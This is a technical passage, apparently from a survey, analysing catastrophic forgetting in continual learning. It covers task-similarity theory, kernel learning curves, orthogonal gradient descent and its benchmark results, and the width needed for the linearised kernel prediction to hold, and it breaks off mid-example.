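Perpendicular tasks don't interfere, but two tasks can only be perpendicular if the model has enough dimensions for both. Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues (2024) analyze both factors in *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting*, again using linear regression with two tasks. Task B has the same labels as task A, and its inputs are A's inputs with some of the dimensions randomly rotated, a tractable stand-in for Permuted MNIST. If the model has p parameters and the rotation acts on m of them, α = m/p measures how dissimilar the tasks are. The data span d dimensions. They average the forgetting over rotations, take the worst case over data matrices, and divide out the scale of the data and of the solution.

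When p is much larger than d, the result is α²(1 − α)². The two-input example explains why. Rotating a random share α of the dimensions gives a vector whose inner product with the original is about 1 − α, so c ≈ 1 − α. The labels agree, so the drift is c(1 − c), and its square is α²(1 − α)². Forgetting is worst when the rotation affects half the dimensions, and rotating all of them causes almost none.

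When d equals p, the result is 2α. The data for B determine every parameter, so the network keeps nothing from A except what also fits B. Forgetting then rises steadily with dissimilarity and is greatest for a full scramble.

Forgetting peaks at intermediate similarity only when the number of parameter dimensions, p, is much larger than the number of dimensions the data span, d. For a full scramble, the formula gives d/p + 2(d/p)² − (d/p)³, which is about 0.12 when d is a tenth of p. A half scramble at the same ratio gives about 0.06. The full scramble causes less forgetting than the half scramble only when d is below about 5% of p. Goldfarb and colleagues found the same change in simulations with random data, where forgetting on task A peaked at intermediate similarity with 3,000 parameters and at the greatest dissimilarity with 500. They also report the pattern in a fully connected network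 trained on permuted images.

### When only the targets differ

Lin, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning*, isolate the other kind of similarity, between the tasks' true weights. They draw every task's inputs from the same Gaussian distribution, so input overlap differs between pairs of tasks only by chance. Each task has its own true weight vector, w_A for task A and w_B for task B. With n examples per task and p parameters, one task's data leave a share r = 1 − n/p of parameter space undetermined. Error is the squared distance between the learned and true weights, which equals the error on fresh, noise-free data.

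After training on A from zero, the expected error on A is r‖w_A‖², because the network knows nothing about the undetermined directions. Training on B then does two things to the weights. In the share n/p of directions that B's data determine, it replaces whatever was there with B's weights, which wipes out some of the old error and brings in a new one proportional to the distance between the targets. Elsewhere it changes nothing. The expected error on A becomes r²‖w_A‖² + (n/p)‖w_B − w_A‖², and the forgetting is the difference:

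(n/p) ‖w_B − w_A‖² − r(1 − r) ‖w_A‖².

Label noise adds a further positive term. Between two tasks, forgetting grows as the targets move apart, and it can be negative. If the targets are identical and n is half of p, learning B lowers the error on A by a quarter of ‖w_A‖², because B is more data for the same problem. If the two weight vectors have equal length and a correlation (cosine) of ρ, training on B improves A when ρ is above 1 − r/2. This threshold is close to ½ when there are far more parameters than examples. When there are barely more, it is close to 1, so almost any difference between the targets raises the error on A.

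Evron and colleagues could not have found negative forgetting, because they measure error on task A's training data, which is zero after training on A and cannot fall further.

Lin and colleagues checked the two-task result with a convolutional network on MNIST. Task A was to decide whether a digit was one of 0 to 4, and task B was to decide whether it belonged to another set, whose overlap with the first varied. Forgetting fell as the overlap grew. With no overlap, B's set was 5 to 9 and every image had its label reversed, which is the opposed-target case at c = 1. Lin and colleagues connect this with the earlier finding that intermediate similarity is worst, because they count tasks that use the same features in opposite ways as neither similar nor unrelated. The literature uses "intermediate similarity" both for such tasks and for tasks at an intermediate angle, which are different cases.

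With four tasks, they report that forgetting can rise when the first two tasks become more similar, provided the other two have nothing in common with them. They describe the coefficient on the distance between tasks 1 and 2, (1 − r)(r³ + r² − r), as negative, but it is negative only when r is below about 0.62, so the effect disappears in heavily overparameterised models. The term −r comes from the error on task 2 immediately after the network learned it. A dissimilar first task makes that error larger, so forgetting, which is measured relative to it, comes out smaller. The error averaged over all tasks at the end of training always falls as tasks become more similar. Their MNIST network, trained on four such tasks, showed the same rise in forgetting.

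Under the same formula, forgetting is lower when dissimilar tasks are adjacent and early in the sequence. With two categories of task and two tasks in each, alternating between categories minimises forgetting. *Formalizing Forgetting* (2026) reports a contrary result for online continual learning, where forgetting in a sequence of two similar and four dissimilar tasks grew as the second similar task moved further from the first. Its bounds support keeping similar tasks close only in some regimes, so the best order probably depends on the training procedure and the definition of forgetting. The two papers' results agree for pairs of tasks, as forgetting in *Formalizing Forgetting* also increased with the number of classes that a later task did not share with the first.

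### Average-case learning curves for the kernel

Linear regression on Gaussian inputs treats every direction alike, whereas a neural tangent kernel has large eigenvalues for some patterns and tiny ones for others. Karakida and Akaho use a real kernel spectrum to calculate the test error of an infinitely wide network, averaged over datasets and targets. Inputs for both tasks come from one distribution, and the labels are noise-free values of two target functions. Each target is a random combination of the kernel's eigenfunctions, with larger coefficients for larger eigenvalues. The target correlation ρ is the correlation between matching coefficients in the targets of tasks A and B. The targets are identical at ρ = 1 and unrelated at ρ = 0. The calculation uses the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous but whose predictions have closely matched kernel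 regression experiments.

For a task with N examples and kernel eigenvalues η_i, the theory needs three quantities. A constant κ solves Σ η_i/(κ + Nη_i) = 1. From it come

q_i = κ/(κ + Nη_i) and γ = Σ Nη_i²/(κ + Nη_i)².

The number q_i is roughly the fraction of pattern i that the network has still to learn. It is 1 with no data and falls towards 0 as data accumulate, fastest for patterns with large eigenvalues. The number γ lies between 0 and 1. Training on B alone gives a test error of Σ E_{B,i}, where E_{B,i} = q_{B,i}² η_i²/(1 − γ_B) is the contribution of pattern i. Training on A first changes the error on B to

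Σ [2(1 − ρ)(1 − q_{A,i}) + q_{A,i}²/(1 − γ_A)] E_{B,i}.

If A has far more data than B, every q_{A,i} that matters is near zero, and the bracket reduces to 2(1 − ρ). Starting from A then beats starting from scratch only if ρ is above ½. The Gaussian model gave the same threshold for the effect of B on A. After A, the network has to learn the difference between the two targets. The mean square of that difference is 2(1 − ρ) times the mean square of B's target, so when ρ is below ½ the network has more to learn than if it had started from scratch. Karakida and Akaho also prove that task A hurts performance on B, whatever the amounts of data, if ρ is below √γ_A/(1 + √γ_A), which is always under ½.

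The error on A after both tasks is

Σ [2(1 − ρ)(1 + F_i) η_i² + q_{A,i}² E_{B,i}/(1 − γ_A)],

where F_i is a combination of q_{A,i}, q_{B,i} and γ_B. The factor 1 + F_i is zero when B has no data and approaches 1 when it has plenty. With ample data on both tasks the second term vanishes and the error on A settles at 2(1 − ρ) Σ η_i². Since Σ η_i² is the mean square of the target, that is the error of a network that has replaced A's function with B's. At ρ = 0.9 it is 20% of what a network that always outputs zero would score, and at ρ = 0.5 the trained network does no better than that. Before B, the error on A was close to zero. So with enough data, task A suffers for any ρ below 1.

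For the same amount of data, similar targets can help the second task and still harm the first. At ρ = 0.9, learning task A well first cuts the error on a small task B to a fifth of what it would otherwise be, while training on a large task B raises the error on A from near zero.

### The same target twice

Even at ρ = 1, when B only supplies new examples of the function learned from A, training on B can make predictions worse, depending on the sizes of the two datasets. If the sizes are equal, test error is lower after both tasks than after one, and lower than the error from averaging two networks trained separately on A and B. The network's outputs on A's training inputs will generally have changed, so it has forgotten something by the training-error measure of Evron and colleagues, even though its test error fell.

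If A has many more examples than B, the error after both tasks is about 1/(1 − γ_B) times the error after A alone. Karakida and Akaho call this increase self-knowledge forgetting. After a large first task, only fine detail remains unlearned, and a few new examples can't determine it. Training still makes the network fit those examples exactly, and the kernel spreads each correction to nearby inputs where it is wrong, much as happens when a model fits label noise. The network still does far better than one trained on B alone. Similarly, a small first task makes the error after a large second task about 1/(1 − γ_A) times what it would be if the network had trained on the second task from scratch.

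For sequences of more than two tasks with equal dataset sizes and no label noise, the theory guarantees that the error on a shared target never rises from one task to the next. Noisy labels add an error that never goes away. When small tasks follow a large first one, the error can rise for several tasks before it starts to fall.

### How far the experiments test this

Karakida and Akaho tested the dependence on ρ by training networks with two hidden layers of 4,000 units each. They used gradient descent on 100 synthetic examples per task, with ten-dimensional inputs, and ran 50 trials. The experiments confirmed that the error on A rises much faster than the error on B as the targets become less alike. To test the effects of dataset size, they ran kernel regression directly, and the results closely matched the theory.

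The experiments on real images are narrower. They used a fully connected network with four hidden layers of 512 units on MNIST, and ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. Both networks were trained with stochastic gradient descent and cross-entropy loss. Each task was a random subset of the same dataset, so ρ was effectively 1. With 500 examples per task, the test error fell from task to task, but it fell less when the labels were corrupted. With 10,000 examples in the first task and fewer in later tasks, the error moved up and down, as in the kernel calculation.

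This is good evidence that dataset imbalance can cause forgetting in ordinary networks, but weaker evidence for the kernel theory. The comparison is qualitative, and many kinds of model would likely gain from more data of the same sort and suffer from overfitting a small batch. Neither image experiment varied the targets. The theory also assumes that all tasks share one input distribution, so it doesn't cover Permuted or Rotated MNIST, whose inputs change between tasks.

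### Different outputs do not interact

All of these results concern a network that trains the same output on both tasks. Karakida and Akaho point out that one task can affect the other only in this case at infinite width, because the gradients of different outputs are orthogonal there. The parameter update on a task is a sum of one term per output, and only output 1's term can change output 1. If a task trains every output except output 1, the shared parameters move but output 1 does not change, however similar the tasks are.

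This doesn't protect a shared head if training on new classes also trains the old outputs. With separate heads, the limit predicts no forgetting, whatever the inputs and targets. Van de Ven and Tolias measured 87% average accuracy on Split MNIST, and any forgetting that contributed to that result needs another explanation.

In a finite-width network, tasks with separate output heads can interfere in two ways. The first is present before training begins. The products of the two heads' random weights average to zero in the infinite-width limit, but they don't quite cancel in a finite network. With one hidden layer of m units, the kernel between two heads is about 1/√m of the kernel within a single head, which is a tenth with 100 units and a hundredth with 10,000. A linearised network of finite width would therefore forget a little. The second arises during training, when learning task B changes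 the hidden features that task A's head uses, while the head itself stays the same. In a lazy network, that change is too small to matter.

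## Can projecting the updates prevent forgetting?

In a linearised network, training on task B changes the output at a task A input only if the parameters move along the output's gradient at that input. In *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues (2020) proposed a way to prevent such movement. Their method, orthogonal gradient descent (OGD), stores gradients from earlier tasks and removes the components of each new update that lie along them.

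### The algorithm

OGD keeps a memory of unit vectors in parameter space, which starts empty.

1. Train on task A as usual.
2. Choose some of A's training examples and compute the gradient of the network's output at each one, using the parameters θ_A.
3. Subtract from each gradient its components along the vectors already in memory, rescale what remains to length 1, and add it to the memory.
4. During training on B, compute the gradient g of B's loss as usual, but subtract its component along every vector v in memory before taking the step: g̃ = g − Σ (g · v) v, then θ → θ − η g̃.
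5. After B, add gradients from B's examples to the memory and continue with the next task.

The memory stores gradients of the output rather than of the loss. For squared error, the loss gradient at an example is the output gradient times the residual (up to sign), so it vanishes once the network fits that example, while the output gradient does not.

Each stored vector has one entry per parameter. Bennani and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 units on MNIST. It has about 90,000 parameters, so one stored gradient takes up as much room as 114 MNIST images. On their colour-image benchmarks, they had to use smaller networks than usual because of the memory required.

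### Why outputs on stored examples stay fixed

Suppose a is a stored example from task A. If the network behaves like its linearised version, the kernel stays constant and the gradient ∇f(a) does not change during training on B. This gradient lies in the span of the stored gradients. Every projected step is perpendicular to that span, so the sum δ of the steps is too. The change in f(a) is therefore ∇f(a) · δ = 0.

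Bennani and colleagues prove this for any number of tasks. The proof holds regardless of how similar the tasks are or how large B's residual is. It covers every input whose gradient is a combination of stored gradients, whether or not that input is in memory.

They also show that the recursion for several tasks still holds under OGD, with a different kernel. If P is the matrix that removes components along the memory, the new kernel is

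K_P(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · P ∇f(x′).

The projected kernel is zero whenever x or x′ is a stored example, so the cross-task block for stored examples is zero, and so is the drift on those examples.

In the example with one input per task, c = 0.5, and targets of 1 at a and −1 at b, plain training on B lowers f(a) from 1 to 0.25. OGD first removes the component of b's gradient that lies along a's gradient, which leaves a vector of squared length 1 − c² = 0.75. The parameters then move a distance of 1.73 instead of 1.5, and the outputs end at exactly 1 for a and −1 for b.

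Joint training gives the same outputs as OGD here, and it does so whenever the memory holds all of A's gradients, there is no penalty, and the kernel matrix over both tasks is invertible. Under these conditions, OGD ends at a parameter setting that fits both tasks and differs from the starting point only by a combination of their gradients. Only one setting has both properties, and joint training ends there too.

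When c = 0.99, the projected gradient has a squared length of only 0.02, so the network learns b about 50 times more slowly than without projection. With opposed targets, the parameters have to move a distance of about 14, compared with 2 for plain training. A finite-width network is less likely to stay close to its linearised version over the longer distance, and projection's guarantee against forgetting depends on it staying close.

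### What the guarantee leaves open

The guarantee covers only stored training examples, but we usually care about performance on test inputs. Suppose a test input a′ from task A has a gradient of length 1 and a kernel value of 0.9 with a, so its output is 0.9 after task A. If its kernel value with b is 0.6, plain training on B lowers the output to 0, while OGD lowers it only to 0.6. But if its kernel value with b is 0.2, plain training lowers the output to 0.6, while OGD raises it to 1.4. In this second case, projection increases the drift from 0.3 to 0.5, because the correction that keeps the output on a fixed also raises the output on a′.

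The theorem's guarantee is also incomplete for networks with several outputs. To save memory, Bennani and colleagues store only the gradient of the correct class's output for each example. At infinite width, the gradients of different outputs are orthogonal, so this does not protect the other outputs. If the tasks share a head, training on B can raise a wrong class's output at a stored example above the correct class's output. The network then misclassifies the example, even though the output that the theorem covers has not changed.

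The proof also requires the parameter update, not just the gradient, to be perpendicular to the stored gradients. Ordinary weight decay pulls the parameters towards zero, which can move them along the stored gradients. The Adam optimiser scales each parameter's step separately, so it can turn a perpendicular gradient into a step that is not perpendicular.

Finally, the theorem assumes that the memory holds every gradient that needs protecting and that those gradients never change. Most experiments on OGD test one or both of these assumptions.

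### The generalisation bound

Bennani and colleagues also bound the expected loss on fresh data from each task after the network has trained on all T tasks. Let task k have n_k examples and residual r_k, and let K_k be the kernel matrix among its inputs, which for OGD is the projected one. With high probability, the loss on task k is at most

(λ²/n_k) r_kᵀ (K_k + λI)⁻¹ r_k + R_T + a sampling term,

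where

R_T = Σ_j √( tr(K_j) · r_jᵀ (K_j + λI)⁻¹ r_j ) / n_j,

with the sum running over all T tasks and tr denoting the sum of the diagonal entries.

The first term is the training error caused by the penalty λ, and it is zero when λ is zero. R_T measures how flexible the learned function had to be to fit the whole sequence of tasks. It grows whenever a task leaves a large residual in directions where that task's kernel is weak. The sampling term shrinks as the last task gets more examples.

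Under plain training, the bound for every task except the last has an extra term:

(1/n_k) Σ_{j>k} ‖K(X_k, X_j) (K_j + λI)⁻¹ r_j‖².

Each part of this sum is the squared drift that one later task causes on task k's training inputs. (The theorem as stated divides by n_T, but the proof gives n_k.) OGD with unlimited memory removes the sum.

Bennani and colleagues conclude that the bound is tighter for OGD. That would follow if R_T were the same for both methods, but projection shrinks some eigenvalues of K_j, which can make R_T much larger. Suppose task A has one input with target 1, and task B has two inputs with targets −1 and 1. All three gradients have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, except that the gradients for A's input and B's first input have an inner product of 0.99. With λ = 0 and the sampling term left out, the bound on task A is about 8.1 for OGD and 6.5 for plain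 training, including the forgetting term. OGD causes no forgetting here, but learning B under the constraint takes a more extreme function, which raises the bound. The theorem therefore does not show that OGD generalises better in every case.

Bennani and colleagues also point out that the upper bound on the final loss is larger when training alternates between two dissimilar tasks than when it finishes all the repetitions of one before starting the other. Alternating was better in the linear model of Lin and colleagues, but their result concerned forgetting, not a bound on the final loss.

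### Choosing which gradients to keep

When memory is limited, the choice of stored directions matters. Doan and colleagues extend their analysis to this case and find that the drift formula changes only in its overlap matrix, where the projection P turns V_AᵀV_B into V_AᵀP V_B. Only the overlap that remains after the projection can therefore cause forgetting.

They apply this to a variant of Gradient Episodic Memory (GEM), an older method that stores examples from each earlier task and uses them to compute the gradient of that task's loss. GEM projects an update only if it would raise one of those losses. The variant, GEM-NT (for "no transfer"), always projects, which makes it easier to compare with OGD.

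GEM-NT protects one direction per earlier task, however many examples it stores. With squared error, that direction is an average of the output gradients weighted by the residuals, so the examples the network fits worst count the most. Making updates orthogonal to it keeps the average loss on the stored examples fixed to first order, but individual outputs can still change in ways that cancel out in the average. If the network fits the stored examples perfectly, the loss gradient is zero, so there is no direction to protect and the network can start to unlearn the task, as Doan and colleagues note.

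Their own method, PCA-OGD, improves on OGD's random choice of examples. At the end of each task, it computes the gradients of a large sample, uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the d directions that capture the most variance, and stores only those. If these are the task's true principal directions, the largest response left unprotected is σ_{d+1} instead of σ_1, and the bound on squared drift shrinks accordingly. In the earlier example with gradients of length 1 and 0.1, storing only the longer one lowers the bound from 1 to 0.01, which is the actual drift.

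The memory saved depends on how quickly the singular values fall. With 100 directions per task, PCA captured 86% of the variance on Rotated MNIST and 79% on Split CIFAR-100, but only 62% on Permuted MNIST, where shuffling the pixels destroys much of the structure. On Rotated MNIST, PCA-OGD with 100 directions per task did about as well as OGD with 200.

Doan and colleagues compared the methods on sequences of 15 tasks for Permuted and Rotated MNIST, 5 for Split MNIST and 20 for Split CIFAR-100. They stored 100 vectors per task. They ran A-GEM in place of GEM-NT. A-GEM is a faster version of GEM that uses a single averaged loss gradient and projects only when an update would raise the loss on stored examples. The table gives average forgetting in percentage points of accuracy.

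| Benchmark | Plain training | A-GEM | OGD | PCA-OGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST | 14.9 | 7.3 | 9.7 | 9.1 |
| Rotated MNIST | 29.6 | 9.9 | 16.5 | 11.7 |
| Split MNIST | 2.0 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 22.7 | 31.4 | 8.3 | 5.4 |

OGD and PCA-OGD reduced forgetting on every benchmark but did not eliminate it. PCA-OGD's advantage over OGD was largest on Rotated MNIST and small on Permuted MNIST, as expected from the variance figures.

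Doan and colleagues also tested PCA-OGD where it should do badly, on generated linear regression tasks whose data spread almost evenly over all directions. The top 25 directions captured only 26% of the variance. OGD with a memory of 25 per task forgot almost nothing, while PCA-OGD's test loss varied widely from task to task. The even spread explains why PCA-OGD lost its advantage, but not why it did so much worse than OGD, since no other 25 directions could capture more of the variance in the same sample.

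### When the stored gradients go out of date

A-GEM protects much less of the parameter space than OGD, yet it forgot less on Permuted and Rotated MNIST. Doan and colleagues attribute this to A-GEM recomputing its gradient at every step, while OGD and PCA-OGD keep using gradients from the end of each earlier task. They found that the kernel's distance from its initial value grew roughly linearly with the number of tasks on the MNIST benchmarks, but barely changed after the first task on Split CIFAR-100, which has 2,500 examples per task. A-GEM did worst on Split CIFAR-100, forgetting more than plain training.

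Bennani and colleagues tested the effect of outdated gradients with a method called OGD+. It stores some examples from each task along with their gradients, and recomputes all the stored gradients with the current parameters at the end of every task. Comparing OGD+ with OGD shows how much of the forgetting comes from gradients that have changed since the network learned the task.

They measured overparameterisation as the number of trainable parameters divided by the average number of examples per task. Their fourth benchmark, CUB200, divides 200 classes of bird photographs into 10 tasks. On CUB200, they trained only a small classifier on top of a frozen pretrained network. The table again gives average forgetting in percentage points.

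| Benchmark | Parameters per example | Plain training | OGD | OGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST | 2 | 19.3 | 9.7 | 6.0 |
| Rotated MNIST | 2 | 26.4 | 17.8 | 8.6 |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 28 | 31.8 | 20.9 | 21.6 |
| CUB200 | 1,166 | 17.1 | 13.0 | 12.9 |

Refreshing the gradients roughly halved forgetting on Rotated MNIST and cut it by more than a third on Permuted MNIST, but made no clear difference on the two benchmarks with many parameters per example. Bennani and colleagues conclude that a changing kernel is an important cause of OGD's forgetting when a network is not heavily overparameterised.

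Outdated gradients reduced accuracy most on the oldest tasks. After all 15 tasks of Permuted MNIST, accuracy on the first task was 33% with OGD, 73% with OGD+ and 76% with A-GEM. On Rotated MNIST, it was 42%, 65% and 76%. On the later tasks, the three methods were nearly equal. Projecting with outdated gradients can even do worse than plain training. In Doan and colleagues' Permuted MNIST runs, final accuracy on the first task was 57% with plain training, 46% with OGD and 35% with PCA-OGD.

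These results are good evidence that the kernel moved in the MNIST networks, but much weaker evidence that overparameterisation makes OGD work. On Split CIFAR-100 and CUB200, where refreshing the gradients made no difference, there were still 21 and 13 points of forgetting with OGD. Those benchmarks also differ from the MNIST ones in their data and architecture, so the contrast could have causes other than the number of parameters per example.

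The small memory is one likely cause of the remaining forgetting, since 100 stored gradients cover only 4% of each task's training examples on Split CIFAR-100. Forgetting is measured as lost accuracy on test images, which the theorem does not cover. The kernel can also change during a task, and OGD+ corrects for this only after the task ends.

Forgetting under OGD also depends on the implementation. With the same memory size on Split CIFAR-100, Doan and colleagues measured 8 points of forgetting and Bennani and colleagues measured 21. Doan and colleagues projected only the updates to the fully connected layers because this gave better results.

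Bennani and colleagues ran two experiments that come closer to testing the theorem, because they measure accuracy on the stored training examples. The first varied the hidden layers from 100 to 400 units, and accuracy fell less in larger networks, as the theory predicts. In the second, accuracy also fell less when the memory grew from 100 to 300 examples per task. The theory does not predict this, because in a linearised network a small memory protects its own examples as completely as a large one. The improvement must come from something outside the theorem, such as gradients that changed during training or changes in the outputs for the other classes.

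OGD also did worse than simpler methods on the benchmarks with the most parameters per example. On Split CIFAR-100, it averaged 62% accuracy over all tasks, compared with 73% for Stable SGD, which is ordinary training with dropout and a carefully tuned learning-rate schedule and batch size. OGD+ was the most accurate method tested on Permuted MNIST, where the constant-kernel assumption is least plausible.

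### Forgetting before training finishes

The generalisation bound applies to a network that has trained to convergence on every task. *Understanding the Dynamics of Forgetting and Generalization in Continual Learning* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to networks partway through training, using the same kernel gradient flow that gives the drift at time t.

They derive both upper and lower bounds on the expected loss, whereas Bennani and colleagues derive only upper bounds. An upper bound on forgetting requires an upper bound on A's loss after training on B and a lower bound on A's loss before training on B.

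Zheng and colleagues find that the cross-task kernel K_AB and the Lipschitz constant of the loss jointly control forgetting and generalisation. Shrinking K_AB helps whether or not training on B stops early. The Lipschitz constant is the most that the loss can change per unit change in its input, so a smaller constant limits how much a given amount of drift can increase the loss.

Orthogonal Penalized Gradient Descent (OPGD) combines projection with a penalty on the size of the gradient. Projection reduces the effective cross-task kernel, and the penalty favours solutions where the loss is less sensitive. The OPGD paper reports that experiments on several benchmarks support its theory and method.

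OPGD builds on a projection step that Zheng and colleagues call OGD+, which may differ from the OGD+ of Bennani and colleagues. Zheng and colleagues describe it as projecting against "gradients of the most recent task evaluated on all prior samples". This probably means recomputing the gradients for earlier data using the network as it stood after the latest task, which is also the idea behind Bennani and colleagues' method. But their method keeps a limited number of examples per task, while using all prior samples would require access to all the earlier data. Results for one version therefore may not apply to the other.

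### The price of protection

Projection can fit both tasks only if some parameter setting fits both. If the tasks share gradient directions but have conflicting targets along them, protecting A leaves an error on B. In the two-input example with c = 1 and opposed targets, b's gradient is identical to a's, so projection removes all of it and the network's output stays at 1 on both inputs. Plain training would have ended at −1 on both. The squared error is 4 in either case, but it is on B with projection and on A without it.

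Störk (2026), in *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning*, shows this with a linear output layer on frozen features. The linear description is exact in this case, and the loss on A rises by half the mean squared drift.

Störk simulated training on task A and then task B in a 24-dimensional feature space. When the tasks used separate directions, projecting the updates kept the loss on A below 10⁻¹⁷ while the loss on B went to zero. When the tasks shared some directions and disagreed on them, training without projection raised the loss on A by 13.94. Projection kept the loss on A below 10⁻¹⁷ but left a loss of 13.94 on B.

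The two numbers match only because of the set-up. Along a single shared direction, let s_A and s_B be the feature's mean square in tasks A and B, and let g be the gap between the two tasks' optimal weights. Plain training leaves a loss of ½ s_A g² on A, and projection leaves ½ s_B g² on B. These are equal only if s_A = s_B. If the feature's mean square is four times as large in B as in A, projection leaves four times as much loss on B as plain training leaves on A.

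Neither plain training nor projection minimises the combined loss on the two tasks. The best single weight for both tasks leaves a combined loss of ½ σ g², where σ = s_A s_B / (s_A + s_B). When s_A = s_B, this is half of what either method leaves. Störk measured the same ratio. As the overlap between the tasks grew from none to complete, the loss from either method rose from 0 to 2.0, while the loss from the best shared solution rose to 1.0.

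Störk also proves that the combined loss of any shared weight vector is at least ¼ σ g² for each shared direction on which the tasks disagree, with σ generalised to allow for several directions. The bound is correct but loose, since the calculation for one direction gives twice that value. A more flexible predictor could do better only if the inputs contain some information about which task they belong to. If an input is equally likely to come from A or B, the best single output is halfway between the two targets.

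Störk calls the error that projection leaves on B recoverable, because the network retains what it learned from A and can learn B later. Forgetting A, by contrast, can be permanent if A's data are gone. But learning B later without harming A requires an addition, such as a separate head or new features that distinguish the tasks.

Projecting every update away from A's directions also prevents any improvement on A that training on a similar task B could bring. In Störk's simulation with limited data, sharing the common directions gave a lower total loss than keeping the tasks separate when the similarity between the targets was above about 0.26. Störk's method, interference-gated functional allocation, therefore projects only against earlier tasks whose similarity to the new one falls below a threshold. The 0.26 figure is specific to this simulation, since the advantage of sharing comes from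 pooling scarce data and disappears when data are plentiful.

The last drawback is limited capacity, because each protected task uses up directions that later tasks cannot use. In Störk's simulation, each task occupied two of the 24 feature dimensions, so there was room for 12 tasks. After that, the old tasks stayed intact, but new ones kept an error that further training could not remove.

On the MNIST benchmarks, projection only slightly reduced the network's ability to learn new tasks. After 14 tasks, OGD had stored at most 1,400 directions for a network with about 90,000 parameters. In the Rotated MNIST experiment of Doan and colleagues, accuracy on the fifteenth and last task was 92.7% with plain training, 91.9% with OGD and 91.3% with PCA-OGD.

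## How wide must a network be for the linear prediction to hold?

The drift formula and the guarantee for projected training both require a kernel that doesn't change. At finite width, the kernel at the start of training differs from its infinite-width limit (the initialisation error), and it then changes as the parameters move (the movement error).

Computing the kernel on the actual network, instead of using the infinite-width limit, avoids the initialisation error. The movement error is harder to avoid, because the kernel changes during training on task B and a prediction made before that training cannot be based on the later kernel.

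### The error at initialisation

The initialisation error typically shrinks as 1/√m, like the kernel between two separate heads, because both come from averaging over m hidden units with random weights. Quadrupling the width therefore typically halves the error. *Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks and Neural Tangent Hierarchy* (Huang and Yau, 2019) proves this rate, up to logarithmic factors, for fully connected networks with smooth nonlinearities.

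Deviations from the infinite-width kernel matter most when two tasks are nearly unrelated. If the kernel of an input with itself is about 1, the kernel entries of a network with 400 units typically deviate from their limits by something on the order of 0.05. An entry of K_AB whose limit is 0.02 could then easily have the wrong sign.

The inverse of K_BB can magnify the error. With n examples in task B, K_BB has n² entries, and deviations of 1/√m in each can add up to a deviation of n/√m in the whole matrix. If that exceeds the smallest eigenvalue λ, the limit gives little information about how far the parameters must move to fit the hardest patterns in B. To rule this out in the worst case, the width m must exceed (n/λ)².

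Wenger and colleagues give an example with a three-layer network of 128 units per hidden layer, a common choice for regression. Its predictions differed greatly from those of its infinite-width limit, and making the network ten times wider didn't bring the finite kernel's predictions much closer.

### How fast the kernel moves

Lee and colleagues proved that under squared error, with a small enough learning rate, the kernel of a network of width m changes by at most the order of 1/√m during training. Their measurements suggest that the change shrinks faster than this as width grows. When they trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers on 128 MNIST images for 131,072 steps, the kernel's relative change shrank roughly as 1/m.

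If both measured rates hold, going from 100 to 10,000 units divides the initialisation error by 10 and the movement error by 100. Most of the error in a wide network would then come from the starting kernel. Consistent with this, Lee and colleagues found that the empirical kernel at initialisation predicted training better than the infinite-width kernel, in a network with five hidden layers of 2,048 units trained on 256 CIFAR-10 images.

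Huang and Yau explain the faster rate by following the kernel's own motion. With the loss averaged over n training examples, the kernel changes at the rate

dK_t(x, x′)/dt = (1/n) Σ_b K³_t(x, x′, b) r_b.

The third-order kernel K³ measures how much K(x, x′) changes when the parameters move along the gradient at b. A fourth-order kernel likewise measures how much K³ changes, and so on. This infinite chain of equations is called the neural tangent hierarchy.

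They prove that K³ starts at order 1/m and that the fourth-order kernel stays at order 1/m. After time t, K³ and the speed at which the kernel moves are therefore both at most about (1 + t)/m, again up to logarithmic factors. The proof covers times up to a little less than √m. Adding up the speeds bounds the total movement by about t²/m at late times, so the result is most useful for training that finishes early and constrains the kernel little near the end of that window.

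In *Asymptotics of Wide Networks from Feynman Diagrams*, Dyer and Gur-Ari (2019) improved the existing bounds on how wide networks evolve under stochastic gradient descent. They used Feynman diagrams, a tool from physics for computing averages over Gaussian variables, which here are the initial weights. They also derived closed-form corrections for finite width and tested them empirically.

### More data and more layers

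Training on more data takes longer, which gives the kernel more time to change. In Huang and Yau's units, fitting n examples takes time of about n/λ times a logarithmic factor. They prove that the training error falls exponentially if the width is at least of order (n/λ)³, whereas earlier work required the fourth power.

Their condition for a constant kernel is stricter. Cutting off the hierarchy at the kernel gives the linearised network. If λ stays fixed and the width m is much larger than n^3.5, where n is the number of training examples, the linearised network's outputs on the training data match the real network's until the end of training. For 100 examples, n^3.5 is 10 million, and for 50,000 examples it is about 3 × 10¹⁶.

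No one could build the larger network, but these conditions are sufficient, not necessary. Lee and colleagues trained a wide ResNet (a convolutional network with residual connections) with 1,024 channels on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and the linearised version closely matched its outputs and accuracy. In their other experiments, the gap between the network and its linearised version grew with dataset size and shrank with width, so the theory seems to predict the direction of the effect correctly but greatly overestimate its size.

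The rates in m also omit depth, which Huang and Yau treat as a constant. Wenger and colleagues point out that some proofs require width to grow as the sixth power of depth, and others exponentially with depth. Hanin and Nica (2019), in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, found that in random ReLU networks both errors, the kernel's relative spread at initialisation and its average change in the first training step, grow exponentially with the ratio of depth to width. By this measure, a network with 100 layers of 1,000 units is no closer to the limit than one with 10 layers of 100 units.

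The size of the initial weights matters too. *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit* (2022) analyses one gradient step in deep ReLU networks without biases. Each layer multiplies the squared length of its input by an average factor of s, which is half the variance of the initial weights. If s is above 1, the change in the kernel grows without limit as the network gets deeper, unless the learning rate shrinks as s^(−L), where L is the depth. If s is below 1, the kernel stays constant in the limit.

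### A kernel that moves

A network with one hidden unit and no nonlinearity shows what the movement error does to a forgetting prediction. Its output is f(x) = a(w·x), where a is a number and w a vector with two entries. It starts at a = 1 and w = 0, so its output is zero everywhere. Its kernel is

K(x, x′) = a² (x·x′) + (w·x)(w·x′).

Training follows gradient flow on squared error, which keeps a² − ‖w‖² at its starting value of 1. That determines where training ends.

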